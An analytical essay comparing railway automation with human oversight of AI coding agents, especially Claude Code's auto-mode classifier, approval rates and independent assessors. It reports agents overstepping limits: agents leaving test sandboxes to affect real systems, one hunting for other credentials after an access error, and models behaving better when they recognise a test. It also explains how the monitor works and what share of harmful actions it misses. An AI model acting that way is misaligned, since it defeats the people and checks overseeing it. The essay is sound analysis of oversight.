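Robotaxi companies took the driver out of the car and hired remote assistants who help when the software alerts them. People who use AI agents on computers are making a similar change. They used to approve each action, but now they increasingly leave approval to an automatic check and step in only when it repeatedly blocks the agent.

The best data come from coding agents, which edit files, run commands and use online services to build and repair software. The AI company Anthropic says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Most published figures on approval also come from Anthropic, which benefits when people let its agents run for longer, so its favourable results deserve some caution.

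### How people supervise agents in late 2026

When an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a shop's payment page, the engineer can approve each command before it runs or watch the work and interrupt. The engineer can also review the result at the end, usually as a pull request (a set of proposed edits that a colleague accepts or rejects). Software can monitor the agent too, either by blocking actions before they happen or by searching the records afterwards.

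Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default. Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in late October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the system handles each action:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, because version control keeps the earlier versions and can restore them.
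2. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks them. It first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier looks again and reasons through the case. This second look cuts the share of harmless actions that it blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. If the agent is running with no user present, the run ends.

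Searching records afterwards covers far more work than anyone could watch, but it can find a problem months late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for unauthorised internet access in about 141,000 records of security tests. The search missed one set of records, so the company did not find a January incident until August. Monthly checks of Washington Metro's track circuits would have had the same weakness.

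### How often users refuse

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts when Anthropic first described auto mode, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

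Many users have turned off the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. Almost half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them have a rule that covers almost any command.

This tends to come with experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study that The Greek Courier (2026) reprinted, describes "a steady accumulation of trust". New users let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from the user.)

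Experienced users have therefore partly switched from approving actions to interrupting the agent, which works only if they are watching. Watching is easy during a typical turn, which lasts 45 seconds. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long when almost nothing goes wrong, as Bainbridge warned about process plants.

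Trust may also be growing because the agents have improved. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Five roles for the user

Railways use the grades of automation to record who does which job. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a similar scale for agents, based on the user's role. The table compares this scale with the closest railway arrangements.

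| Level | What the user does | Closest arrangement on a railway |
|---|---|---|
| L1: operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | GoA1: a driver controls the train |
| L2: collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | GoA2: the train drives itself, and the driver can take over |
| L3: consultant | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over | Japan's GoA2.5: the attendant can stop the train but not drive it |
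| L4: approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs permission | GoA4: controllers deal with a stopped train |
| L5: observer | Reads the logs and has only an emergency off switch | None |

Even an unattended metro reaches only about L4. Its controllers can do much more than switch a train off. They can talk to passengers, restart the train or send somebody to it. An agent at L5 would have less human support than a train on any passenger railway.

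Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice separate from its capability. The grades of automation work the same way, since a train that could run unattended may still have a driver. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones.

However, the scale defines a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. An L2 agent might therefore collaborate closely with its user without any person being involved. To guarantee human oversight, anyone relying on the scale would also have to require that the user be human.

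The test Feng and colleagues propose for assigning a level has a similar problem. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and people give it more help in each round until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs to finish its work, but not how much harm a supervisor would prevent, unless the testers count tasks completed harmfully as failures. New York's automatic shuttle could complete its journeys without help in 1962, but that did not show what would happen in a fire.

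### Seven conditions for removing the driver

The rail and road cases suggest seven conditions that make it easier to remove the driver, and AI agents meet some of them better than trains do.

#### A restricted environment

Kobe kept other traffic off its track, and Waymo keeps its cars inside mapped areas. The equivalent for an agent is a sandbox, an isolated computer or part of one that the agent should not be able to leave. A sandbox works well for tasks such as testing code on copied data.

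But much of an agent's value comes from reaching other systems. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but demanding to maintain, because each new ability needs setting up and any task that needs the internet breaks the isolation. Sandboxes can also have gaps. Anthropic describes security tests, including in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in which agents went beyond the test environment and affected real outside systems or people. A metro operator can walk along its fence, but a company has to check every connection and password an agent might use.

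Giving email, a web browser and an administrator's password to an agent that could previously only edit files in one project is like moving a train from a separated line to an open one.

#### A safe state

An agent has no momentum, so a person can usually stop it safely between two actions. But stopping it only prevents further actions. It does not restore a deleted database or recall an email, and other programs the agent started may keep running. If the agent is halfway through moving customer records between two systems, stopping it could leave both unusable. Stopping a train does not always make it safe either. The oil train parked above Lac-Mégantic was safe only while its brakes had air.

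*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself and how practical it is to reverse. Approving an action does not make it easier to undo. A company can therefore sort actions before the agent starts, let it take those that version control or a tested backup can reverse, and reserve human oversight for the rest.

Irreversible actions may be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's autonomy study classed 0.8% of actions as irreversible, according to gu-log. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would still take about eight that nobody could undo. Whether an action can be undone can also depend on how quickly someone responds. A company that publishes a password can delete the page, but somebody may already have copied it.

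#### A protection layer that does not depend on the agent

ATO can drive a train without being safety-critical because ETCS separately checks the train's speed. The classifier in auto mode has some of this independence. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's commands but removes the agent's explanations, so that they cannot lead it to approve an action. The classifier also never receives the web pages and files the agent has read, which may contain instructions hidden by an attacker.

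However, the classifier is another Claude model, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the agent. Its task is also much harder than that of ETCS, which compares a measured speed with a known limit. The classifier has to judge whether the user's request covers a particular action. In a sample of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

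Tests with deliberate attacks have given mixed results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them, then 7% after improvements. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, outside testers hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result.

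Ordinary access control is closer to train protection. If an account doesn't have permission to delete a database, the agent cannot use that account to delete it, whatever either model concludes. This works only if the agent cannot get other credentials that allow the deletion. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an access error and began searching the computer for other credentials.

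#### Known exceptions and people ready to recover

Metro controllers know most of the exceptions they will face, such as a jammed door or a person on the track. Even for open railways, a European project was able to group unplanned obstacles and events into 59 use cases. For AI agents, auto mode has more than 20 rules on what to block, including mass deletion and switching off security logs. But an agent can do anything software can do, so a list of exceptions for one company's payment system may be useless for another's.

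Calling a person after three blocked actions in a row is a sensible equivalent of alerting a control room, but it helps only if the person is there and can understand the situation. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, so its engineers see the results in the morning. Someone who joins a session after several hours also has to work out what the agent has done before deciding what to do next.

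Paris stationed recovery teams every four or five stations. A company using AI agents can prepare similarly by testing its backups and naming an engineer who can restore the system at night. One failed online service could stop all its agents, so it should also expect several to need help at once, as robotaxis did in the San Francisco power cut.

#### A measured human baseline

The evidence on human supervision of AI agents is better than the evidence on driverless main-line trains. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding tasks with an agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

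This probably underestimates how well people protect their own work, because the testers were not using their own code and had little to lose if something went wrong. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because it fits what the vigilance research found.

These reviewers would also have added little to the classifier. It allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the reviewers refused six of those. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Metro's operators stopped two trains near Rosslyn because they could see what the signalling had missed. A person reading the same command as the classifier has no such advantage unless they know something about the system that is not on the screen.

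Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode included serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because people may choose different modes for different work and an AI model graded the harm.

No one has yet measured how often engineers cause the same damage themselves. Waymo compares its cars with people driving, whereas Anthropic compares its classifier with people checking an agent. A company can use Anthropic's comparison to choose between two ways of supervising an agent. To decide whether the agent should have the job at all, the company would need to know how often its own engineers break the live system.

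#### A settlement with affected workers

RATP had to offer its drivers something because it needed their cooperation for the year when driverless and driven trains shared the line. With coding agents, the person who gives up supervision is often the worker who asked for the agent, and many find the approval prompts a nuisance. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode partly because tired engineers were turning the checks off completely.

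An employer can also decide for everyone. Garner Health, an American health company, used a central setting to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. A change in how people approve commands may not need negotiation. But if agents do more of the work, the company may later need fewer engineers, and by then those engineers will have helped make the agents reliable without agreeing any terms. RATP's drivers, by contrast, had a first agreement seven years before the automatic trains arrived.

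#### An accountable operator

A company that runs an agent on its own systems is easy to identify, and customers would normally complain to it first. Responsibility inside the company is less clear, because the developer trained the model, an administrator chose the settings, and an engineer gave the instruction and perhaps clicked "approve".

That click is good evidence that the engineer approved the action, so the engineer is an obvious moral crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for the system's failure, even if nobody could properly review hundreds of prompts. The EU's new product liability rules may move some responsibility to the developer when the software is defective. The Santiago case suggests requiring a risk assessment by a named person and an expiry date, which would also suit a decision to switch off approval for a live system.

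### A worked example: an agent on a live system

This example involves a coding agent that can change an online shop's live servers and database. The numbers below are illustrative, except the catch rates for quick approval and the automatic check, which come from Anthropic's test.

- The agent takes 500 actions a day that change the live system.
- One action in 1,000 would do harm, which makes 50 in 100 days.
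- Somebody who approves quickly spends 10 seconds on each action and catches 14% of the harmful ones.
- A careful reviewer spends three minutes on each action and catches 70%.
- An automatic check catches 89%.
- Ten of the 500 daily actions are irreversible, and they include half of the harmful ones.

| Supervision | Review time per day | Harmful actions that get through in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
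| None | None | 50 |
| Quick approval of every action | 1.4 hours | 43 |
| Careful approval of every action | 25 hours | 15 |
| Automatic check only | None | 5.5 |
| Automatic check, then careful review of irreversible actions | 0.5 hours | 3.6 |

Quick approval takes more than an hour a day and prevents little harm. Careful approval of everything would take three full-time reviewers and still do worse than the automatic check. The last arrangement takes half an hour a day and lets through 3.6 harmful actions, of which fewer than one is irreversible.

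A review is worth its cost if

probability of harm × catch rate × damage > cost of the reviewer's time.

If a reviewer costs €80 an hour, three minutes of review cost €4. After the automatic check has removed most harmful actions, reviewing every remaining action saves money only if a typical harmful action would cost more than about €52,000. Reviewing only the irreversible actions saves money if that cost is above about €2,100. Rio Tinto used similar reasoning when it put its obstacle detectors at level crossings and left most of the line without them.

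These results depend heavily on the careful reviewer catching 70% of the harmful commands that the automatic check misses. In Anthropic's test, people did worse on those commands than on the others. If the careful reviewer's catch rate fell in the same proportion, to about 27%, two irreversible harmful actions would get through in 100 days. A better reviewer would have separate evidence, such as the result of a trial run of the command on a copy of the database.

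The example also treats each action as a separate risk. An agent that is wrong about which database is live could take 50 harmful actions in an hour after months without one. A limit on how much it may change in a day would reduce the damage from such a mistake even if nobody noticed it. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when changes to live systems could do serious damage.

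### Where trains and agents differ

Before a train runs, engineers specify what its control system must do. A movement authority ends at an exact location, and a test can show whether the train stopped before it. Instructions to an agent are rarely that exact. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which does not clearly allow a force-push that overwrites the project's shared history.

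More precise instructions would help only to a limited extent, because people use a general agent partly to avoid describing every step. A railway can list the functions that replace a driver and test each one, but nobody can list everything a general agent might be asked to do. The agent's test results may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform on a new task.

Agents also change much faster than trains. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described auto mode, and by July 2026 outside testers were working with Sonnet 5. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test agents and issue certificates that cap their autonomy. A certificate would lapse if the agent's model, tools or environment changed. Australia's rail regulator handles new kinds of operation in a similar way, but a certificate for an agent might last only a few months. Feng and colleagues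 suggest faster renewal after minor changes, but the Yokohama accident, which came from a new combination of proven parts, is a reason to be careful about this.

Frequent changes also make rare failures hard to measure. In the worked example, the agent would take six days to complete 3,000 actions. If all were harmless, that would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one action in 1,000 is harmful. Showing that fewer than one in a million is catastrophic would take three million actions, or more than 16 years. Combining records from many companies would be much faster, but only if they used the same model for similar work and shared records of their failures.

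Unlike a train, which brakes the same way whether or not an inspector is on board, an AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its assessment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that newer Claude models behaved better than one that had caused trouble. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree on whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. If it was awareness, good test results could lead people to remove supervision too early. In that case, records from ordinary work are more useful than tests, just as Waymo's crash record on public streets is more convincing than a record from a test track would be.

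Finally, copies of an agent share the same faults. Any fleet with common software has this problem, as the stopped robotaxis in Wuhan showed. With agents, a fault can spread further because thousands of unrelated companies may use the same model, and some may also use it to check the agents' work. Ten copies of one model might all overlook the same thing for the same reason, which ten human reviewers would not do.

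AI agents are easier to supervise than trains in some ways. A developer can run the same agent thousands of times on copied data without endangering anybody, whereas a railway has to schedule a test train and close the line. The developer can also keep a complete record of every command. Once somebody finds a fault, one update can correct every copy.

### Removing people without building anything

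Paris spent €600 million and eight years on Line 1 before the last driver left, whereas a Claude Code user can change the permission mode by pressing two keys. London kept its drivers mainly because replacing them would have cost too much. For agents, cost is a reason to remove supervision, because supervision is the expensive part and removing it requires no platform doors, tunnels or new trains.

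Converting a railway was also expensive, so somebody had to write a business case, the board had to approve it, and a regulator had time to examine it. Human supervision of an agent can disappear through a series of small decisions that nobody reviews together. A user allows one type of command, then a broader one, and eventually starts every session with the checks off. The company may still believe that a person approves everything. Even if the approval prompts remain, a reviewer who accepts them all by habit provides little oversight.

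Auto mode is a better example of removing people. Anthropic tested it against manual approval first, published its failures and kept a way to call a person. It adds protection for users who had already switched every check off, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may reduce protection for those who read each command carefully.

Companies face commercial pressure to go further. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more pull requests, according to Anthropic, although the most active engineers may also be the most likely to use it. The default rules block an agent from deploying software to a live system, but customers can edit those rules. A company that has had no trouble for six months will be tempted to edit them to allow this, even if six months is far too short to measure the risk of a rare disaster.

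The law slows this down in some areas. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The EU postponed this requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

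Most coding agents will probably fall outside Article 14, because writing software is not on the list. Where the article applies, a company could satisfy a careless reading of it by adding an approval button, even if reviewers catch very little. A regulator could prevent that by asking for evidence from a test like Anthropic's, in which dangerous actions are planted among real ones to measure how many the reviewers stop.

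### Outside assessors

Rio Tinto had to convince a regulator that could refuse to let its trains run, whereas the makers of the most capable AI models rely more on assessors they have invited. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

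METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that estimate in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing evidence that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

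A railway could make the same kind of argument for a driverless train that never exceeds walking pace. The argument is sound, but it no longer holds once the train gets faster. Similarly, if the models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do enough damage, a record without catastrophes is a poor reason to reduce supervision of their more capable successors.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR's team has since gained access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according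 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

That restriction has already limited what one outside reviewer could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the removals were important, which is better than removing evidence without telling readers. But readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check the evidence themselves, whereas other railways could after the Yokohama accident.

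Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. The last objection is the most serious. Even with better access, an assessor can report that supervision is inadequate but has no power to keep it in place, whereas a rail regulator can withhold approval.

Even a regulator with full powers would have no settled standards to apply. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard safety claims for an auditor to check. For the worst failures of AI agents, there are no established rules to follow and no proven system to compare with, so estimating the risk is the only one of the three routes open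 to a European railway that remains.
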